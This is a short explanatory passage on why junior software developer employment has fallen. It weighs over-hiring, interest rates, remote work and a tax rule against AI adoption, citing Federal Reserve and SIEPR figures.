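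The decline in junior programming jobs is well documented, but its cause is disputed. Every rival cause applies to junior developers, who mostly work in an industry that over-hired, depends on investment, allows remote work and faced the new tax rule. These causes probably explain most of the decline up to 2023. Since then, AI has probably contributed too. Junior employment has fallen most at firms that adopted it, and agents have become good at the small, well-defined tasks that beginners used to get. Nobody has reliably measured AI's share of the decline. According to the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the Federal Reserve research on coders estimated that their employment grew about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. But that estimate covers coders of all ages and assumes that nothing besides AI affected coders in particular.

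Interest rates have since fallen and the government has suspended the tax rule, so the next few years will be a better test of AI's effect. According to SIEPR, by July 2026 job advertisements for software developers had been growing faster than those for other occupations for a year. Yet employment of developers aged 22 to 25 was still far below its level when ChatGPT appeared. If employers fill the new vacancies with experienced people despite these changes, AI will become a more convincing explanation, although remote work could also lead employers to favour experience.
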